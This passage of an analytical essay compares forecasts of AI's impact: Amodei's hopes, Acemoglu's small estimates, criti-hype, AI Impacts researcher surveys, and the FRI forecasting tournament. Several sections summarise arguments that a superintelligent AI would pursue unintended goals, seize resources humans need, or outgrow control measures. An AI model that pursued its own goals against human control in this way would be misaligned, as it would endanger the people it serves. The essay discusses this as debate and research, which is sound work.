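Amodei's case for a huge and good change starts from "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works many times faster than a person. He expects some limits on their speed, because cells take time to grow, patients take time to recover in clinical trials, and some data doesn't exist yet. But he thinks a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to read or edit genes, account for much of the progress in biology, and that the AIs could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

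Amodei's essay is a conditional forecast, like RAND's growth figures for Agent World. It describes what could happen if people avoid the dangers, so a reader can accept all its claims about biology and still think the good future is unlikely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train an AI until it behaves well in tests instead of writing its goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the resulting goals will differ from the ones the engineers wanted. They argue that people couldn't stop a superintelligent AI from pursuing its own goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, so the AI would eventually take the ones people need to stay alive, and nobody would get to try again.

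In a comment on the Five Worlds post, Yudkowsky said this AI could have thousands of different desires, most of them easy to satisfy, and need not be the fanatic critics often picture, which cares only about making paperclips. He said the result for humans would be the same if even a tenth of those desires could use up whole galaxies and none of them required happy humans.

Barak replied that people have learned from bad experience to preserve resources and other species, partly because nobody can predict what will turn out to be useful. Even a very intelligent AI would be uncertain about the future, so it would have a reason to keep humans around. This is a decent argument that an AI wouldn't wipe out humanity within minutes, but it doesn't show that people would live well. An AI could keep its options open by preserving a few thousand people in a reserve, or just their DNA.

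Another reader, Shion Arita, questioned whether AI would want to expand. Humans want to because natural selection favoured creatures that made more copies of themselves, and he saw no evidence that the way people build AI pushes it in the same direction. If he is right, an AI could be enormously powerful without wanting the galaxies. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* raises a different objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and a long story about a fictional AI named Sable instead of testable claims. That is a good objection to their title's claim that everyone will die, but a weaker one against someone who merely thinks they have a 10 percent chance of being right.

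None of these objections is that superintelligence would be too weak to destroy humanity. Amodei and Yudkowsky also largely agree about how powerful AI could become, but they disagree about how likely people are to make it safe in time.

Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which includes people misusing AI on purpose. They put Yudkowsky's estimate above 95 percent and that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at zero. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks of AI. In January 2026 he followed it with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about how AI could turn on its makers, help terrorists build weapons, help governments seize power, and put people out of work faster than they can find new jobs.

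Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines, using his hopeful essay for replacement, his writing on export controls for dominance, and his estimate of catastrophe for extinction. They acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way. Someone who read only Amodei's 2024 essay would call him an optimist but might call him a gloomer after reading only the 2026 one. An expert can spread her probability over several futures without contradicting herself, and Amodei's case shows that strong hope and strong fear can both follow from thinking that AI will be very powerful.

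### Small effects that could go either way

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the American economy.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the total.
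3. Where they used it, costs would fall by about 14.4 percent.

A saving of 14.4 percent on 4.6 percent of all work comes to about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Wynne and Derr already thought 0.3 points a year was small. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate to less than 0.53 percent because the experiments behind it had mostly tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

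The calculation covers existing work getting cheaper but leaves out new scientific discoveries, which Acemoglu didn't expect to have much effect within ten years. Amodei's case rests mostly on those discoveries. The savings figures also come from experiments with early chatbots, and better AI could raise all three numbers. So the estimate is reasonable for the narrow question of how much AI will save on existing work, but it is a poor guide to how much AI could ever change.

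Acemoglu also pointed out that AI could raise gross domestic product (GDP) while making people worse off. Suppose a company uses AI to make its social media app harder to put down. People spend more time on it, advertisers pay more, and GDP rises, even if users wish the app didn't exist.

To estimate how large this effect could be, he used an experiment in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students about TikTok and Instagram. On average, students wanted about $53 to quit one of these apps for a month while everyone else stayed on it, but they would have paid about $19 for everyone, including themselves, to quit together. They used the apps mainly because they didn't want to be the only ones missing out. So for every $53 the apps seemed to be worth to a student, the student actually lost $19. If AI products like these added 2 percent to GDP, welfare would fall by 2 × 19/53,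 or about 0.72 percent.

Acemoglu meant this as an illustration, not a prediction. Still, the loss is about as large as his entire estimated productivity gain, so on his numbers AI could turn out slightly good or slightly bad overall. The example also shows why growth is a risky measure of either how much AI changes or whether the change is good, since an economist who looked only at GDP would record a 2 percent improvement.

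The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more firmly on the bad side. According to Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job*, their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that much of what companies sell as AI is more a carefully packaged illusion than a scientific breakthrough, and that it serves old goals such as cutting labour costs. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, says they see AI as mostly useless, with "little upside and massive downside", including damage to the environment.

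But if AI does massive harm, it changes a lot. Bender and Hanna think AI's abilities are limited, but weak technology can have large effects when people trust it too much. If a health service replaces its telephone nurses with a chatbot that gives worse advice, the nurses lose their jobs and the patients get sicker. Two people could therefore agree that AI will do great harm while disagreeing about whether it works.

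The reviewer complains that their picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020 and that they admit they don't use it. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI is mostly useless. It matters less for the claim that employers will use AI to cut wages, because employers can also do that with AI that works well.

The computer scientist Cal Newport has a similar combination of views. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, but he thinks their attempts can still cause harm.

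### How much is "normal"?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, although their term "normal technology" also sounds like a small change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that they could count as sceptics only in Silicon Valley, and that their expectations for AI's effect on jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists expect. They also don't use "normal" to mean predictable. They point out that AI companions and chatbots that feed people's delusions took most observers by surprise, while many widely predicted harms, such as AI swinging elections, haven't happened.

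Their main claim is about speed. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new technology to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Early adopters start making simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to a world where everyone has software made just for them. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, though far better technology has existed for decades, because replacing it means changing large institutions.

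This is why Narayanan and Kapoor didn't want new supporters who joined them because GPT-5 disappointed. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, so neither a weak new model nor a brilliant one should change whether anyone agrees with them. This is consistent, but it means that news about AI's abilities hardly tests their view. To test it, researchers have to measure how quickly people and companies change what they do.

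In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors, with help from the researcher Nicholas Carlini. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All of them expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical work. They expect that for at least 50 years people will keep many jobs because they do them better than AI. After that, they expect people to still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI.

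*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that if this is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean, "normal" is the wrong word. It is certainly confusing, because they expect the world in 2030 to look much as it does now but think that by the end of the century the change may be as large as the industrial revolution. On a graph of magnitude, they belong on the left for 2030 and well to the right for the end of the century.

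*AI 2027* predicts that the large change will come much sooner. At the time of the joint statement, the median dates on the *AI 2027* side for "strong AGI", AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. That side agreed that AI would broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI came into use within ten years, the results would not be normal at all.

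The two groups also disagree about whether people can stay in control. Everyone who signed the statement thought that nobody yet knew how to align AI with people's values. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other safeguards, such as keeping AI away from critical systems, can make up for this. The *AI 2027* authors agree that such safeguards help with weaker AI, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which takes their side, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

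So the two groups give fairly similar answers about whether weaker AI is manageable, but disagree about much stronger AI. They are a real example of people who, like Ann and Ben, agree about how likely a smaller change is to go well, although Ann and Ben also agreed about the larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how people define it, so it is hard to find out what they would think if it existed.

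Speed also affects how well things go. If AI takes decades to change the economy, governments can see problems coming and pass laws, and workers can retrain. They can't do that if the same change happens in two years. So two people could agree about everything AI will eventually do and still disagree about whether it will be good, just because one expects it to happen faster.

### Selling AI by praising it or fearing it

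Some critics think predictions of doom and predictions of plenty both advertise the same product. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for this in a 2021 essay. LeCun (2023), recommending the essay, described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on the hype of the technology's promoters. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to AI.

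Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Facebook sells ads by telling advertisers that it can influence people, and a critic who says Facebook swung an election makes the same claim. Similarly, the journalist Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI benefits when people believe its product could remake or "unmake" the world, because businesses want to buy something that powerful.

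In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies. When scientists found that smoking was dangerous, cigarette companies called for more research and tried to create doubt. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with talk of possible future dangers. Bender and Hanna make a related point when they call boosters and doomers, in KQED's words, "flip sides of the same coin".

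This theory of why people warn about AI explains some cases much better than others. It may explain an executive who warns about AI's dangers while selling it, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence. Some of the warnings are also older than the companies. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the drives he expected advanced AI to have, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI began. Companies can also advertise by denying danger. When LeCun praised the idea of criti-hype, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building its own AI.

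People's motives can't settle whether their warnings or hopes about AI are right. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. An executive could exaggerate the danger for money and happen to be right. Hoffman expects some people to dismiss his optimism as hype because he has invested in so many AI companies, and answers that he invests because he believes AI can do great good. He may well be sincere, but that doesn't make him right, since sincere investors often lose money.

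The criti-hype charge is more convincing as a complaint about magnitude. If AI turns out to be much weaker than people expect, Amodei's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears will both be wrong for the same reason. But agreeing on magnitude doesn't make two people allies. A drug company and a regulator may agree that a new drug is very strong but disagree about whether it cures patients or kills them, and the regulator's warning wouldn't be an advertisement for the drug.

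Amodei and Yudkowsky's agreement about how powerful AI could become is also only weak evidence that they are right. People who expect miracles from AI and people who expect it to kill everyone have read many of the same books and argued with each other for years, so their views aren't independent. What AI can do and how people are using it are better evidence of how much it will change than the number of famous people on both sides who say the change will be enormous.

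Calling everything hype is also a problem, because it does little to help people AI is already harming. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics of AI, say they think their fellow critics spend too much time on bubbles and scams. They write that people are already losing visas because an AI tool flagged something they said.

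## Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts and of language-technology researchers

Amodei, Yudkowsky and Acemoglu are well known partly because they hold striking views, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary AI researchers think. AI Impacts invites thousands of people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys, whatever their opinions. According to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round.

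Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The combined forecast gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

In the same round, researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3 percent on average. The median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. AI Impacts asked three slightly different versions of this question. Across all three, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

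These answers cover only outcomes in which AI's effects are both very large and very bad. A researcher who says 10 percent might put the other 90 percent on a far better world or on one much like today's.

The answers also don't show what researchers want done. AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 39 percent chose faster progress and 35 percent chose slower. In the latest round, 34 percent chose each. The median chance that researchers gave to extinction doubled between the two rounds, but the share who chose slower progress hardly changed. The share who chose *much* slower progress did rise, from 5 to 9 percent.

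### Five answers to two questions

AI Impacts also asks how good or bad the outcome would be if HLMI existed, and respondents divide 100 percent among five answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the medians for 2016. In 2019 a separate team asked researchers almost the same question, but with a lower bar for HLMI (machines that together do almost all economically relevant tasks). *Forecasting AI Progress* reports those results. Grace and colleagues reported the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey in a paper whose journal version appeared in October 2025.

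| Effect of HLMI | 2016 median | 2019 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The medians don't add up to 100 because the middle answer in each row can come from a different person. The means do add up, but a few very confident people can shift them a lot. In 2023, at least half of the researchers gave "extremely good" a probability of 10 percent or less. The mean was 23 percent, so the more hopeful half must have averaged at least 36 percent.

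In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these net optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of the net pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together".

That is fair as long as readers don't treat a 5 percent chance as a dire concern in itself. Optimists and other respondents still answered quite differently. Overall, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If 48 percent of the optimists did, about 79 percent of the others must have as well.

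### Unfolding the scale

"Extremely good" and "extremely bad" are at opposite ends of the answer scale, but both describe a huge effect. To see how large an effect respondents expect, you have to group the two extreme answers together and the two moderate answers together.

With the 2023 means, this gives the following:

| Size of the net effect | Good | Bad | Total | Bad share of good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
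| Extreme | 23% | 9% | 32% | 28% |
| Moderate | 29% | 18% | 47% | 38% |
| Neutral | – | – | 21% | – |

(This is simple arithmetic on the published averages, and not a finding of Grace and colleagues.)

Good outcomes get 52 percent of the probability and bad ones get 27 percent. Bad outcomes make up 28 percent of the probability given to extreme outcomes but 38 percent of that given to moderate ones, so in this sample the extreme outcomes lean more towards good. Mowshowitz expects the opposite, with AI likely to go well at level 8 on Silver's scale and badly at level 10.

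The tilt is small, though. If size and sign were independent, bad outcomes would have the same share, about 34 percent, among both the larger and the smaller outcomes. The extremely bad answer would then have a mean of about 11 percent, two points above its actual 9. Without the neutral answers, the correlation between a larger outcome and a good one is only about 0.1.

On the scoring from +2 to −2, the 2023 means average +0.39. A group that put 39 percent on "on balance good" and the rest on neutral would get the same score. The scoring assumes that an extreme outcome is worth exactly twice a moderate one, which hardly anyone believes about human extinction. If an extremely good outcome is instead worth ten times a moderately good one, HLMI has a positive expected value on the 2023 averages unless the extremely bad outcome is more than about 27 times as bad as a moderately bad one. Plenty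 of people think extinction is worse than that. They could accept all of the researchers' probabilities, including that a good outcome is nearly twice as likely as a bad one, and still not want anybody to build HLMI.

### Why the extremes may lean towards the good

The labels could explain the whole tilt. AI Impacts gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as its example of an extremely good outcome and "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad one. Extinction is the more extreme of the two, since human flourishing arguably already grew rapidly in the twentieth century, when people in many countries began to live decades longer. A researcher might put a modest golden age under "extremely good" and a lasting dictatorship under "on balance bad", because the dictatorship leaves people alive. She would then seem to think that large changes tend to be good, even though she had only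 followed the examples.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the surveys, says it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction.

The tilt may also be temporary. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 14 percent in 2022 and 9 percent in 2023. If it had stayed at 14 percent in 2023 and the mean for extremely good outcomes were unchanged, bad outcomes would make up 38 percent of the extremes, the same as their share of the moderate outcomes.

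Even if the tilt is real, the averages don't show that any single researcher thinks larger changes are more likely to be good. Imagine that only two people, Clara and David, answer the survey:

| Effect of HLMI | Clara | David | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 54% | 4% | 29% |
| On balance good | 27% | 24% | 25.5% |
| More or less neutral | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 3% | 36% | 19.5% |
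| Extremely bad | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Clara thinks a non-neutral outcome has a 10 percent chance of being bad, whether it is extreme (6 out of 60) or moderate (3 out of 30). David thinks the chance is 60 percent, also for both extreme (6 out of 10) and moderate outcomes (36 out of 60). Neither thinks that whether an outcome is good or bad depends on how extreme it is. But when their answers are combined, bad outcomes make up 17 percent of the extreme outcomes and 43 percent of the moderate ones.

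This happens because Clara, the optimist, also expects larger effects. The averages show a link between size and sign across people that doesn't exist in any one person's forecast. The real survey may include some people like Clara, since the hopeful half of respondents pulled the mean for "extremely good" far above the median. The tilt nearly disappears with the 2023 medians, which such people affect much less. Bad outcomes then have 5 of the 15 points at the extremes (33 percent) and 15 of the 40 in the middle (38 percent).

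Grace and colleagues put the anonymized answers online, so anyone can work out each person's share of bad outcomes at each size of change. If most people have about the same share at both sizes, the tilt in the averages comes from differences between people. If most people have a lower share at the extremes, the tilt comes from how individuals think about large changes or how they read the labels.

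### A huge change with a middling result

The folded table measures the size of the net gain or loss, not how much AI changes the world. Respondents were told to assume HLMI exists, and it is hard to imagine HLMI leaving the world as it was. A researcher who chooses "more or less neutral" therefore probably expects big good and bad effects that roughly cancel.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely global technological progress is to speed up dramatically after HLMI arrives. This question comes closer to measuring only how much change researchers expect, because it doesn't mention whether the speedup would be good. The median answer was 20 percent for two years after HLMI and 80 percent for thirty years after.

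So the typical researcher thinks a dramatic acceleration is likely, while researchers on average put only 32 percent on extreme outcomes. A person who gave both answers would have to put at least 48 percent on futures where technological progress accelerates dramatically and the result is neutral, fairly good or fairly bad. In one such future, new medicines might arrive every week while most people no longer have a job or a say in how their country is run. The comparison is rough, because it compares a median with a mean and not everyone answered the question about progress. But the gap is so wide that many researchers must expect an enormous change without expecting an extreme result. On the triangle of possible outcomes, they are far to the right but close to the middle line.

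Researchers are less sure about an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research, including research on AI, and progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave the argument for this about an even chance of being broadly correct.

### When one answer moved and the other stayed put

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers became less hopeful about HLMI but did not expect it to bring less change. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 percent. The median for a dramatic acceleration stayed at 80 percent, and the median for AI being vastly better than humans at every profession within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50 to 60 percent. If views about magnitude and valence were tightly linked, you would expect them to rise and fall together.

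The date by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance moved by only one year between those surveys, from 2061 to 2060, so thinking it was closer doesn't explain why they became less hopeful either.

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, by contrast, as ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. The median chances of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes didn't change, and the mean chances of both fell slightly. Researchers thought HLMI was much closer, but they didn't expect its long-run effects to be more extreme or more harmful.

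That is weaker evidence about magnitude, because expecting AI sooner is different from expecting it to change more. It is still evidence against the idea that people who come to expect AI sooner automatically become more afraid of it. The latest round fits that idea better, since the expected date moved five years closer and the median estimate of the chance of extinction doubled.

These comparisons are all between averages for different groups of people. They show that the typical answer to one question can change while the other stays the same, but not whether the two are linked in an individual researcher's thinking.

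Differences between groups within a survey tell a mixed story too. In 2023, women generally gave less probability than men to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. That is a difference about size without an obvious difference about sign, and a survey that reported only one average score could easily miss it. (Only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so this is a comparison with a fairly small group.)

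By contrast, the regional group that expected HLMI sooner was also more pessimistic. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than everyone else and gave a higher median chance of extinction or permanent loss of power. This difference between groups may not reflect how individuals connect the two expectations. Local news coverage might make people expect HLMI sooner, while local experience of governments or companies makes them expect worse from it. Within Asia, the researchers with the earliest dates might be the most optimistic.

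Researchers' individual answers could settle this better. In 2023, about 1,700 people gave usable dates for HLMI, and everyone had to answer the question about its effects to continue the survey. Comparing each person's date with the five probabilities they gave for HLMI's effects would show whether those who expect it soonest also expect the worst, the best or the most extreme results.

### How wording changes the answers

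Some of the researchers' answers depend heavily on wording. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two groups should have given about the same forecast, but the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

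The questions about extinction have a similar problem. One version covers human extinction or permanent loss of power from any future advances in AI. Another covers only cases where humans can't control advanced AI. Everything in the narrower version is also in the broader one, so the narrower version can't be more likely. Yet the median answer to the narrower version was 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for the broader version was 5 percent. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent directly contradicted themselves. The narrower version probably got higher estimates because it describes how the disaster could happen, which makes it easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

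A question that mentions only disasters may inflate the probability researchers give to large, bad changes. In 2023, when respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, 38 percent of them gave "extremely bad" at least a 10 percent chance. When AI Impacts asked only about extinction or permanent loss of power, between 41 and 51 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the version of the question. The 18.3 percent average from the latest round therefore doesn't show that researchers' fears have doubled from the 9 percent in the 2023 table, because only the question behind the 9 percent required respondents to consider good outcomes too.

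In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers described by Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk when answering an open question about their main concern. That doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. In the latest AI Impacts round, 83 percent of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 43 to 46 percent thought the same about scenarios in which powerful AI with the wrong goals takes over decisions or causes a catastrophe.

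### Who answered

About 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, and about 10 percent did in the latest round. People who fear AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering $50 and describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

Two checks in the FAQ are fairly reassuring about whether worried researchers were overrepresented. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction as everyone else, 5 percent, and they can't have joined because they were preoccupied with the subject. Only 5 percent of people left before the end, and 5 percent skipped the extinction question. Even if both groups were the least worried people of all, the median would still be 5 percent.

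The checks are less reassuring about how much change researchers expect. Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of people who had answered and a sample who hadn't, and found that industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among those who answered as among those who hadn't. The companies building the most advanced AI have also been publishing less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people, so their staff are probably underrepresented in the latest round. If those researchers expect larger effects, both good and bad, as Amodei does, the surveys understate how much change the field as a whole expects from AI, though the average balance of good and bad could still look about right.

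A survey that misses some groups can also hide or create a link between the two views. Suppose researchers in companies expect huge benefits and researchers in universities expect small harms. A survey of only the university researchers would find no link, because they would all agree. So the small tilt in the 2023 averages may not hold for AI researchers in general, even apart from the problem with the labels.

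### Language-technology researchers and two smaller polls

The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents, who had published at computational linguistics conferences, said whether they agreed with a series of statements. One was that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed.

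The statement combines the size of an effect (as bad as nuclear war), its direction (bad) and a very low standard of likelihood (plausible). Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe and an 80 percent chance of ending poverty could agree with it, so the 36 percent who agreed aren't necessarily all pessimists.

The 64 percent who disagreed may also have had different reasons. Some may think AI is too weak to do that much damage, while others may expect it to transform the world safely and do a great deal of good. These two groups hold opposite views about how much AI will change. Others may expect the catastrophe to come after 2100, or think the danger comes from people using AI as a weapon, which isn't clearly a decision "made by AI".

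In the AI Impacts survey of the same year, 48 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. NLP researchers weren't necessarily calmer than the rest of the field, because the questions differed. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and set no time limit for the outcome, while the NLP researchers considered only this century, without that assumption. Only about 5 percent of the NLP survey's target group took part (327 of 6,323 people), so those who did may also have been unusual.

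In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Twenty percent were extremely optimistic, 52 percent somewhat optimistic, 15 percent somewhat pessimistic and 2 percent extremely pessimistic. Folded like the AI Impacts scale, these answers also lean more towards the good at the extremes, with pessimists making up 9 percent of the people who gave extreme answers and 22 percent of those who gave moderate ones.

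But "extremely optimistic" could refer to how large a benefit someone expects or how confident they are that AI will be beneficial. One professor might be certain that AI will make life slightly better, while another might think it has a decent chance of curing every disease. Both could call themselves extremely optimistic, though only the second expects a large change. Folding a scale like this one can't separate size from confidence. Asking people to divide up probabilities among outcomes has the advantage of keeping the two separate.

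The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech. In the long run, 48.5 percent expected AI to have a fairly or very good effect on humanity, 19.4 percent expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7 percent expected an extremely negative one. About 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Since 48.5 and 64 percent add up to more than 100, at least 12 percent of the researchers must both expect AI to be good for humanity and find that risk at least somewhat plausible. The poll is far too small to reveal much about the whole field.

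## Sceptics and worried forecasters who debated AI risk

AI Impacts collected researchers' opinions but didn't ask them to defend their views to anyone who disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had participants try to persuade each other. They included experts on AI and other threats, and *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in past tournaments had been unusually accurate.

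*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. That difference is modest compared with the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

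Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for worrying. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project. Over eight weeks, eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants debated on a forum and in one-to-one video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

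### Two months of argument and hardly any movement

The participants' main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this more narrowly than most people do, as either human extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, keeps the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a permanent dictatorship over eight billion healthy people.

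| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but little of this was due to the sceptics. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now looked more likely. Another went from 21 to 18 percent because regulation might make AI safer. The first expected AI to do less, or to do it later, while the second may have expected just as much from AI but thought people would handle it better.

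Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well, because by the end both groups could list the other side's best arguments in roughly that side's words. Stubbornness is also common in adversarial collaborations like this one. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said there was no shift, and about 41 percent said it was complicated.

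### Agreement about the machines, but not about what they would do

The two groups saw nearly the same chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 88 percent.

That forecast covers only what AI will be able to do. If it covered how much AI will change the world, the study would be excellent evidence that the size of the change and its danger are separate questions, because the groups would agree on the size while differing more than a hundredfold on the danger. The sceptics gave a 20.4 percent chance, and the worried group 4 percent, that someone develops powerful AI by 2100 but people don't use it widely, because it costs too much or governments hold it back. Sceptics also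 argued that some important jobs would still need humans, and that robots would lag far behind software.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked two other questions that come closer to measuring how much AI will change. The first was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43 percent in the worried group and 2 percent among the sceptics. The two groups didn't overlap, since the lowest forecast in the worried group was 15 percent and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2 percent.

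The second was when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. This is close to Silver's description of a 10 on his scale. Some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad. The median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said never.

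Most of the sceptics also expected AI to change the world enormously, but about four centuries later. Their view of the danger shifts similarly over a longer period. FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause any of several bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome happens | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
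|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in those thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics gave bad outcomes a 30 percent chance and the worried group gave them 40 percent. The sceptics' first three figures add up to almost 40 percent, not 30, because the medians come from different people. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with Karger, is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the thousand years.

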